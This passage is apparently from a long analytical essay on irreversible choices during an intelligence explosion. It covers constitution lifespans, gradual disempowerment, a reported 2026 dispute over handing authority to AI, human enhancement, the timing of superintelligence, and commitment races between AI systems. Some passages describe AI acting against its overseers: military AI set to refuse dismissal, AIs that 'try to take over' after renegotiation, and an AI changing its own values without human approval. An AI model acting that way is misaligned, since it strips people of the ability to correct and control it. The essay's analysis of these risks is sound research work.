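MacAskill gives several reasons why rulers would keep trying. Power helps people protect whatever they value, and leaving the future open may seem reckless to someone who fears that fascists will take over. During an intelligence explosion, rulers might also install mass surveillance as a temporary defence against homemade bioweapons, then find that it helps them stay in office.

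Julius Caesar extended his power in a similar way. Roman dictators traditionally served for up to six months. Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then received it for ten years and finally for life. Senators stabbed him to death within weeks of the last extension. The longer terms had not made him safer, partly because he still had to meet his opponents in person and had dismissed his bodyguard.

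### Do constitutions get safer with age?

Written constitutions provide better evidence about permanence than a single dictator does. The political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg studied some 760 national constitutions adopted since the US one took effect in 1789. These lasted 16 years on average, and typically about 10 in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America (University of Illinois, 2007).

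According to one summary of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, but the publisher's description of the book gives a typical lifespan of nine years.

Even the longer figure implies much worse odds than 95%. If half of constitutions survive 19 years and the yearly risk is constant, each has a 69% chance of surviving ten. With 69% odds for every doubling term, the chance of completing twenty terms would be about one in 1,500.

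A constitution's yearly risk of failure probably changes with its age, however. Ginsburg speaks of "a lot of infant mortality" among constitutions. In a post on I-CONnect, a blog about constitutional law, Elkins compares how the risk changes with age to how the risk of divorce changes over a marriage. If young constitutions fail most often, the survivors face a lower yearly risk, as lock-in escape velocity requires.

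But the average risk can fall even if no constitution becomes safer. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 10% chance of failing each year, and the other half have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 5.5%, but after 20 years most of the fragile constitutions have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 2.2%. A falling average is therefore weak evidence that rulers or institutions use their time to make themselves more secure.

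Constitutions can also fail because a ruler is gaining power. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats ambitious executives as a principal threat to the constitutional order, and finds that wars and other crises destabilise it too. The Soviet Union went through three constitutions in 69 years, with the same party in power until almost the end. A regime can thus outlast its constitutions, so their lifespans are better evidence of how well documents restrain rulers than of how long rulers last.

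On the doubling schedule, the Soviet Union collapsed just before the end of its third term. The US Constitution, the oldest national constitution still in force, would now be in its fifth. The later terms make up nearly all of the 10.5 million years, and no national constitution has reached them, so any argument that a government could last that long has to rest on what AI would change.

### A handover nobody decides on

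People might also lose control through many small decisions that each seem sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people reasonably well because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. As machines take over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

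For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could neglect its citizens' health and education without losing much revenue. Its citizens might vote for laws that protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could lobby against those laws and influence public opinion, then grow richer still. A company that kept people in charge out of principle would lose business to competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", because people would no longer have the economic and political power to regain it.

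Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which voters choose the candidate who offers them the most money and are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy, choose where money is invested and shape what everyone believes.

The objection that the lists already cover gradual disempowerment is partly right. The argument is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still have control and the real problem is that too few people own them, and that if the systems don't, the problem is misalignment. But competition can push owners into choices that none of them would make if the others held back. An owner who can switch off an AI system at any time may still be unable to do so without losing out to competitors.

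It is also unclear whether institutions neglect people as soon as they no longer need them. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one even though its government now gets a huge income from oil, which takes relatively few workers to produce. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people less, but gives little evidence about what happens when it doesn't need them at all.

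AI systems might also help people notice the drift and coordinate against it, if those people act early. A hospital that lets AI choose its patients' treatments can reverse the decision a year later, while it still employs doctors who can do the job. After twenty years without training any, it would first have to rebuild the profession. Such a decision may become irreversible gradually, without anyone ever having voted on it.

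### The dispute of November 2026

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. She describes the argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone.

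Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Leaders at rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios, which published Mills's report, that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though some dread it.

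Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. Even if autocracy were more efficient, he said, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, which included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

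The three executives all publicly oppose government by AI, while their companies build systems that do more and more work on their own. The evidence that some Anthropic employees favour going further is second-hand, and doesn't show how many do or which decisions they have in mind. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that anyone will soon propose a formal transfer of power.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for government, because much of governing consists of tasks. A state could let AI set interest rates, then choose which benefit claims to investigate, then draft laws, without ever deciding to let AI govern. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same process.

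Building the next generation of AI is one task that Amodei would insist humans supervise, because capabilities might otherwise grow faster than people could control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September. His limit therefore depends on how well people can supervise work they no longer do themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, supervisors could still approve or reject an AI system's decisions, but they would have little basis for choosing.

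A deliberate handover might be easier to reverse than a gradual one if the law set a review date and let people dismiss the system. But the handover would be as permanent as an AGI-enforced constitution if people also gave the system control of the armed forces and told it to refuse dismissal.

### Would a temporary government leave?

MacAskill recommends expiry dates for major laws and institutions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he cites as a precedent Thomas Jefferson's 1789 proposal to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, so an older law would no longer have the consent of a living majority. The calculation would give no such limit for a population that had stopped ageing.

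A renewal clause gives opponents a chance to end a law, but they still need enough votes to block its renewal. Legislators often renew temporary powers or make them permanent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001 with 16 surveillance provisions that would expire after four years unless renewed. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several extensions.

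Intelsat, the satellite network, is MacAskill's example of a temporary arrangement that worked. Its interim agreement took effect on 20 August 1964 (UK Treaty Series, 1966). The agreement required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, according to a 1967 paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, 60 days after two-thirds of the interim members had joined it (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The deadline applied only to the recommendations, so a member that liked the interim terms could still benefit from delaying the permanent agreement.

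MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The United States also gave up some power when the terms changed. Its representative, the company Comsat, started with 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement capped any member's share at 40%.

But the United States needed the other members, because international telephone calls required other countries to take part. An AGI project might need its partners only at first. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and MacAskill expects this to give them considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. A project with superintelligence could eventually learn to make the chips itself. Its partners then could not make it renegotiate, even if the interim agreement required it to.

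Forethought recommends a time limit for the first AGI project anyway, because people would design a better world government with more thought and AI's help. The founders could enforce the limit with the same methods that might make a regime permanent. They could build the project's military and police AI to stop obeying the interim board on a fixed date unless the member countries' parliaments voted to renew the board's powers. For this to work, the board must not be able to vote on its own renewal or retrain the AI before that date.

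If the parliaments couldn't agree on a successor to the interim board, they might renew it simply to avoid leaving the army without a commander, and they could do so at every deadline. The founders would therefore have to name a fallback in advance, such as returning each country's forces to its own government.

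## Does changing human bodies and minds belong on the list?

Around the turn of the century, writers who feared permanent changes to humanity were often worried about biotechnology. They thought parents might choose their children's genes, drugs might reshape personalities, and people might stop dying of old age. Human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people beyond ordinary health, gets much less attention in lists focused on AI. Of the recent lists, only MacAskill's two August 2025 essays make altering human minds a central subject.

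### Inherited changes are slow

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) worried that genetic engineering could undermine human equality. He argued that democracies extended rights to women and African-Americans as people came to see that all humans are much alike. If rich parents could buy better genes for their children, that likeness might disappear. The changes would be "handed down permanently" to every descendant, so an elite could turn its social advantages into biological ones. He wanted governments to allow treatments for disease but prevent attempts to redesign people.

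*Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* (Wienmeister, 2022) defends the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection to parents choosing their children's genetic traits. Habermas argued that grown children can reject parts of their upbringing but can't reject the genes their parents chose. He thought they might therefore struggle to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as their parents' equals. He made an exception for treating disease, because a future child could be expected to agree. Critics reply that genes alone don't determine who someone becomes. Wienmeister answers that the argument is about how people understand themselves, so it doesn't depend on how strongly genes shape them.

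The change Habermas called irreversible is irreversible for one person. A population could probably undo it, since parents able to edit a gene into their children could edit it out of their grandchildren. They would also have time to notice a mistake. Suppose 1% of newborns carry an edit, and carriers leave 10% more descendants per generation than other people. Treating the two groups as separate lineages, the ratio of carriers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows 1.1-fold each generation. Carriers become the majority after *n* generations, where

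1.1ⁿ = 99, so *n* ≈ 48.

At 30 years per generation, that takes more than 1,400 years. Deliberate choice would be faster. If the share of newborns with the edit doubled every generation, it would pass half after about 170 years. Even if every parent chose the edit starting tomorrow, about half of all people would still lack it 30 years later, because the world's median age is a little over 30.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) compared how fast humans reproduce with how fast minds that run on computers could be copied. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. A copied mind is an adult immediately, and a population of such minds could double in days or less. If it doubled every day and there were enough computers to run every copy, a single mind would become 8.6 billion in 33 days. A company can also change the values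 of an AI system that millions of people use by replacing the model, which may take only hours.

This difference in speed is a good reason for enhancement to rank lower on the lists than it once did. An intelligence explosion might produce better tools for editing genes, but the edited children would still need years to grow up. Progress has also been slow. In *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, Walker counts only three babies born with genes edited by CRISPR, the main gene-editing tool, since the book appeared. All three were born in China, in 2018 and 2019.

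A change can matter long before it reaches most people if the first adopters are powerful. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom argued that a population could preserve its values indefinitely only if its members neither died nor changed their preferences, or if they passed those preferences on undiluted. He was asking how beings that enjoy life could survive competition from more efficient ones that don't. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill discusses technologies that would meet the same conditions, and worries about whose values they would preserve.

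### Longer lives

MacAskill says death limits how long any set of values or rulers can last. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

Copying matters more than long life in this example, because a single ageless Stalin would still have depended on guards and colleagues. Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if they didn't age, which suggests that most lose power for reasons other than ageing. But the estimate assumes that ageless rulers would behave as rulers do now. MacAskill points out that people who expect to live for centuries have more to gain from keeping power, even if they care only about their own comfort.

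Fukuyama worried about voters and employees as well as rulers. In a society where people don't die, someone might compete for a job with a great-great-grandparent, and older workers might have to step down and retrain. He also thought that people form their view of the world by 25 or 30 and then keep it, so political change often has to wait for a generation to die. His example in 2002 was Russia, where he said only people over 65 voted Communist and the party would disappear once they had died. In the 2021 parliamentary election, the party came second with about 19% of the vote.

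Opinion can also change while the people who hold it are still alive. According to Gallup polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Roughly two-fifths of the adults of 2021 had turned 18 since 1996. If all of them had supported it and support among older people had stayed at 27%, the total would have been only

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 27% ≈ 56%.

Many older people must therefore have changed their minds. Longer lives would probably make opinions change more slowly, but the evidence doesn't suggest that opinions would stop changing.

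Life extension would have permanent effects mainly by letting people hold on to power indefinitely. A nurse who lived for a thousand years would entrench nothing, and a term limit would still remove a president who didn't age. Such limits would be easiest to pass before the people they affect have stopped ageing. Permission to use anti-ageing treatments would also be hard to withdraw, because a ban would leave existing users to grow old and die.

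### Designed preferences

MacAskill expects developers to be able to choose what AI systems want. With advanced enough technology, parents could probably choose the preferences of their biological children too. A dictator who could design citizens to support the regime wouldn't need to watch them, and could safely let them vote.

Moral change could also end without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, people might stop it by designing the next generation to share their morality. With that ability, slaveholders in 1750 would presumably have made sure that their children approved of slavery. MacAskill suggests that progress may depend on creating new beings without pushing them too hard towards particular moral views.

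A conviction lasts this way only if each generation passes it on very accurately. If 95% of each generation inherits it and nobody regains it once lost, 60% hold it after ten generations and 0.6% after a hundred. If 99.99% inherit it, 99% still hold it after a hundred. Software could reach that accuracy, but genes almost certainly couldn't, because they influence temperament more than they determine opinions, and children also learn from people other than their parents.

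The permanence therefore comes mostly from control over the design and little from biology, because a company that can retrain its AI systems, or parents who want something different for their next child, can abandon an earlier choice. The exception is a design that makes those who have it want to repeat it. Each generation would then design the next the same way, even if nobody stayed in power throughout. Habermas worried about children who would resent what their parents had chosen, but children designed to approve of the choice wouldn't complain, so a mistake would be harder to notice.

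### Fixed convictions

People can now change their own beliefs and desires only clumsily, by finding new friends, reading different news, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and desires precisely. Digital people could do this most easily, because their beliefs would be stored in code or in a neural network's weights. A religious zealot might choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence. A party member might make their loyalty permanent to prove their devotion. More moderate people might face social pressure to make themselves incapable of accepting views that their community finds repugnant.

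Bostrom's 2004 paper describes another motive. In a struggle over resources, rival coalitions might bargain for the support of people who could prove, perhaps through a scan of their minds, that they would never defect. Even someone who wasn't a fanatic would then benefit from making their loyalty permanent.

Some of the permanence comes from the altered mind itself, whether biological or digital. The technology used to fix a belief in place could probably undo the change, but the believer would never ask for that. The effect on everyone else still depends on how much power the believer has. MacAskill's long-term concern is people who modify themselves and also hold power for an extremely long time.

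They could be ordinary voters as well as dictators. Suppose 40% of voters make themselves certain that a constitutional amendment is wrong, and amendments need a two-thirds majority. If these voters age normally, most will be dead within 50 years and the amendment can pass. If they don't age, they can block it until new voters reduce their share to a third, which requires the electorate to grow by a fifth. That could take a very long time in a society with few births.

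### Deaths during a delay

The opposite complaint is that lists of irreversible choices cover the dangers of people living too long but omit early deaths. Some lists even include recommendations to slow AI progress or technological growth. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. If superintelligence would bring cures, some people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived, and their deaths can't be reversed.

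Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching with a probability *x* of disaster raises life expectancy if

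(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. This compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
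| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In more detailed versions, he finds that a pause is often most useful after AGI exists but before it is widely deployed, when researchers can test the actual system. The best pause at that stage usually lasts months or a few years. He warns that a pause meant to be brief could turn into a permanent ban.

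The simple model exaggerates the harm of short delays because it sets everyone's chance of dying at a constant 2.5% a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk falls to 19%. With the real death rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%, although this threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older.

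The 97% threshold also depends on the assumption that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable. Someone who thought it only twice as valuable would accept a risk of at most 50%. Bostrom allows for such preferences in later versions, but the mild risk aversion he takes from health economics would lower the threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people now alive, although many of them care about future generations. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life.

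Bostrom says he considers only existing people. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he put off the analysis of existential risk and might never do it. He also says there that choosing the best timing overall would require other considerations. His 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and future generations count.

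Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death in those years. About 620 million people would die during the delay. The lower risk would save 1% of the 8.3 billion people now alive, or 83 million on average, so the delay would be worse for them as a group. Lives saved would equal lives lost if extinction meant the loss of 62 billion lives, including those of people not yet born. That is about 54 billion more people than are alive now, or roughly 400 years of births at about 130 million a year. A person who gives full weight to the next few centuries would therefore accept a delay that someone concerned only with the living would reject.

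This also affects whether the deaths belong on a list. They probably don't meet MacAskill's conditions for persistent path-dependence, because nobody can predict how they would change the value of civilisation in the distant future. But for someone who prioritises people alive now, they may be the largest irreversible loss from waiting.

Treatments that slowed ageing, if developed without superintelligence, might help rulers stay in office, but they would also let more people survive a long delay in launching it. In Bostrom's example, medicine cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

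## Should commitments towards agents we will never meet be on the list?

The case for delaying an irreversible choice assumes that learning more can't hurt, but some decision theorists describe choices where it can. These choices involve commitments that work only if other agents expect us to keep them. Those agents may be rival AI systems, or civilisations too distant to ever exchange signals with us.

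### Three theories of choice

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. According to evidential decision theory, it should choose the action that would be the best news, counting both what the choice causes and what it reveals about the world. According to updateless decision theory, it should follow the plan that would have looked best before it learned what it now knows.

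Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, compares the first two with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each make a private choice. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

A causal decision theorist defects, because no player's choice affects anyone else's and defecting always pays $5 more. An evidential decision theorist notices that cooperating is a sign that similar people will cooperate too. Suppose it makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by a probability *d*. The expected gain is then

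19 × $2 × *d* = $38*d*,

which exceeds $5 once *d* is above about 13%.

The updateless theory differs from both in another of the paper's examples. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being a person who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so causal and evidential reasoners keep their money. An updateless agent pays anyway.

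### Cooperating without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, based on each one's reasoning about how the other decides. Oesterheld proposed a form of it that researchers now call evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, so it may well contain agents who think about such problems the way we do.

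Suppose a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can produce one more unit of what she values, or 100 units of what art lovers elsewhere value. Far away, an art lover surrounded by art faces the reverse choice. If the woman's generosity makes the art lover one percentage point more likely to be generous too, she breaks even, because 1% of 100 units equals the one unit she gave up. If their choices are more strongly correlated, both can expect to gain much more than they give up.

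Neither agent ever finds out whether the scheme worked. It also depends on distant agents caring about what happens here, and on us being able to guess what they value. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about their values, for instance by studying how evolution shapes moral concerns. Perhaps his most important practical recommendation is to make sure future superintelligent AI reasons correctly about decision theory, because it could do the rest far better than we can.

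### When learning more does harm

In one version of Hofstadter's game, a postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells each of them that nearly all the others will defect. After that, a player's own choice is almost no further evidence of what the others will do, so even an evidential decision theorist defects. The prediction comes true partly because everyone heard it, and if all 20 players would otherwise have cooperated, hearing it costs each of them $33.

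A legislature considering an unrepealable rule had reason to wait for information, but here the players would have done better to commit to cooperating before the postal worker spoke. They can't forget what they heard, so they may have lost that chance for good. The commitment also has to be firm, because if others expect a player to reconsider on hearing bad news, they can learn little from the promise about what that player will do.

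The decision theory an AI system starts with could have lasting effects. Oesterheld points out that a causal decision theorist who expected someone to copy or predict her would want to bind herself in advance, because her commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But she would have no reason to extend that commitment to distant agents whose decisions it can't affect. An AI that rewrote itself on this basis might leave them out permanently, while one that started with evidential decision theory might include them.

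### Commitment races

In a game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver yields | Second driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver commits | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gets a payoff of 4, because the other driver prefers 1 to 0 and swerves. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences will race to commit first.

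They will also want to do so before they have thought carefully. Suppose a driver who commits at once runs a 20% risk that the other is doing the same unseen. Waiting to learn more would remove that risk, but there is a 40% chance that the other driver commits visibly in the meantime. The two options are worth

committing now: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

waiting: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8.

Ignorance helps here because a driver who sees the other's commitment has to give in. If both drivers follow this reasoning, they crash and get nothing, although they could have had 3 each.

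In Kokotajlo's account, which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. Two AI systems in different galaxies could therefore race to commit without exchanging a message, if each can work out how the other reasons. An AI that thought for long enough about a distant bargainer might discover a commitment it would then have to accommodate, so it would have a reason to commit before thinking further.

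His main example is a pair of AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose they have 100 units of energy to divide, and the second can't use more than 50. One standard rule for fair bargaining, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the two shares and gives each AGI 50. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets 67 and the second 33. If the first AGI has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they demand 67 and 50 units, or 117 in total. Each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in a war that neither can call off.

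Threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems would resort to them. Kokotajlo replies that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and may find it easier to prove that it has done so. He isn't certain that the problem is big. His argument also assumes that agents ignore how a threat came about, whereas many people refuse to reward bullies even when refusing hurts them.

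*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally dismissed the problem, arguing that an AI could resist distant influence by not simulating other agents until it had committed. Within days, its author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still hoped the proposal would stop small clashes between commitments from becoming disasters.

### Making conflict harmless

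One proposed fix would make conflict less destructive without changing what each side demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to send an army. If both send one, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

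The parliaments jointly instruct their commissions to send only a political leader, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as the original, so they should play it the same way. Where they would have gone to war, the two leaders instead make incompatible claims, and each country's actual payoff is 1. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an undefended rival.

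This is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change that leaves every party at least as well off however they would originally have played. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission sends an army a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Replacing −3 with 1 in those cases raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know these odds to see that neither country will be worse off.

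Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why players in Chicken can fail to agree on a fair outcome. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, neither thinks a coin toss is an improvement, and a driver with doubts has a reason to hide them. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could argue over who should gain most. Agents who never meet cannot use such payments.

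*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another method, "renegotiation". Each agent hands its decision to a program that bargains as the agent would have anyway. If the programs are about to clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both agents.

The fallback may still be terrible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs disagree about what values to give a successor, and one demands half the influence while the other demands 80%. Originally the clash would have set off a doomsday device, but after renegotiation both AIs try to take over instead.

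Agents might also demand more once they expect clashes to be harmless, as insured drivers may take more risks. Others would then have less reason to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out how to prevent this. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AIs could rule them out by accident.

For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. But one kind of safe improvement requires the AI to change its values by adopting a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it comes to care about so that enemies will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't make it. The developer could avoid this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any human.

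### Commitments that can learn

A different fix would let an agent correct a commitment it made in ignorance. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider Alice, who plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. If Alice will never swerve, an ordinary opponent foresees this and swerves, so she loses nothing. If she would swerve when challenged, the opponent drives straight and she loses 1. If they crash, she loses 10.

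Alice commits never to swerve. Later she realises for the first time that some opponents are reckless and will drive straight whatever she does. If she thinks she should have put the chance of facing one at 25% from the start, she loses 2.5 on average by keeping her commitment and would lose only 1 by swerving. A "closed-minded" Alice keeps the commitment, while an "open-minded" Alice switches to the plan she should have adopted at the outset, given the possibilities she now knows about.

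Ordinary opponents can exploit her open-mindedness by driving straight on to make her think of reckless drivers, so that she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no way of revising plans can always be both optimal by the agent's improved understanding and immune to such manipulation. They prefer optimality, and accept that others will sometimes take advantage of it.

This is a harder version of the problem facing the founders of an AI-enforced constitution. The founders could decide in advance which amendments to permit, but Alice would have to decide how to respond to ideas she has never had, while her opponents choose which ideas to show her.

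### Philosophical views that an aligned AI might inherit

People might leave all this to an AI that is smarter than they are and shares their goals. DiGiovanni, who wrote the research agenda, has argued elsewhere that such an AI could still start with poor views on what he calls "wisdom concepts". These affect what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but no test can clearly show which view of them is right. He names eight areas:

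- Metaphilosophy: what counts as good philosophical thinking, and how it differs from drift or manipulation.
- Epistemology: what makes a belief rational when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
- Ontology: what the world is ultimately made of, and what sort of thing an agent is.
- Unawareness: how to act when important possibilities haven't occurred to anyone.
- Bounded cognition: how a mind with limited time should treat conclusions it hasn't worked out.
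- Anthropics: what observers should infer from the fact that they exist and see what they see.
- Decision theory: what makes a choice rational, and even what counts as making one.
- Normative uncertainty: what to do when unsure which of these standards to follow.

Mistakes in one area can spread to others. For example, an AI's views on anthropics heavily affect which distant agents it should cooperate with. An AI might also commit to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, but define "wiser" by the rules of probability it accepts now. If it later rejected those rules, it would still be committed to following them.

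DiGiovanni argues that people can check whether an AI writes working code and can observe that it hasn't seized power, but neither check shows that it has good attitudes to questions without checkable answers. The first AIs that people trust with those questions will shape what later ones think. He imagines an AI that assigns a 0.213 probability to distant superintelligences deciding as it does, then can't justify the principles behind the number.

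Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, has similar worries. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he recounts moving from anthropics to decision theory and then to metaphilosophy, after finding the first two very hard to solve completely. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a podcast conversation with Moorhouse, discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. It also discusses whether AI systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. An obedient AI could make the problem worse if it could persuade its owner of several incompatible answers, leaving the owner no good way to choose among them.

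This is a reason for caution but gives little guidance. If nobody can verify which philosophical views are correct, people who try to give AI better starting views may pass on their own errors. The more modest aim would be to keep AI systems willing to revise such views, but Alice's difficulty then arises again whenever those systems have rivals.

### Messages to the stars

Signalling to aliens is a simpler candidate, because it requires no unusual theory of choice. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message travels at the speed of light, so nothing can catch up with it.

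In 2015 a group of scientists and technologists called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages to possible alien civilisations, because a hostile one might be listening. Supporters of sending them reply that advanced aliens could probably detect our radar and broadcasts already. Each transmission is irreversible, but its effect on the long-run future is probably small if the nearest aliens are as far away as some models suggest. Nobody knows whether contact would help or harm us.

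### Why most lists leave the entry out

Many philosophers would reject the first step of the case for cooperating with distant strangers. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both, though Oesterheld finds the arguments for taking only the closed box much more convincing.

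Causal decision theorists can still worry about commitment races between AI systems that will meet. A driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel influences the other driver by ordinary cause and effect. Their objection therefore removes commitments towards agents we will never meet from the list, but leaves the danger that two AI systems on Earth will lock in incompatible demands.

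Some decision theorists think an agent need not commit early because it can act later as if it had. An updateless agent would follow the plan it would have chosen before learning more, so the new information would do it no harm. This would remove the deadline if other agents expected it to behave this way. But an opponent who had expected something else might already have made an unconditional threat. The agent would also need to know what it would have chosen, which is difficult if its earlier beliefs were poor. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the decision to become updateless as itself a commitment.

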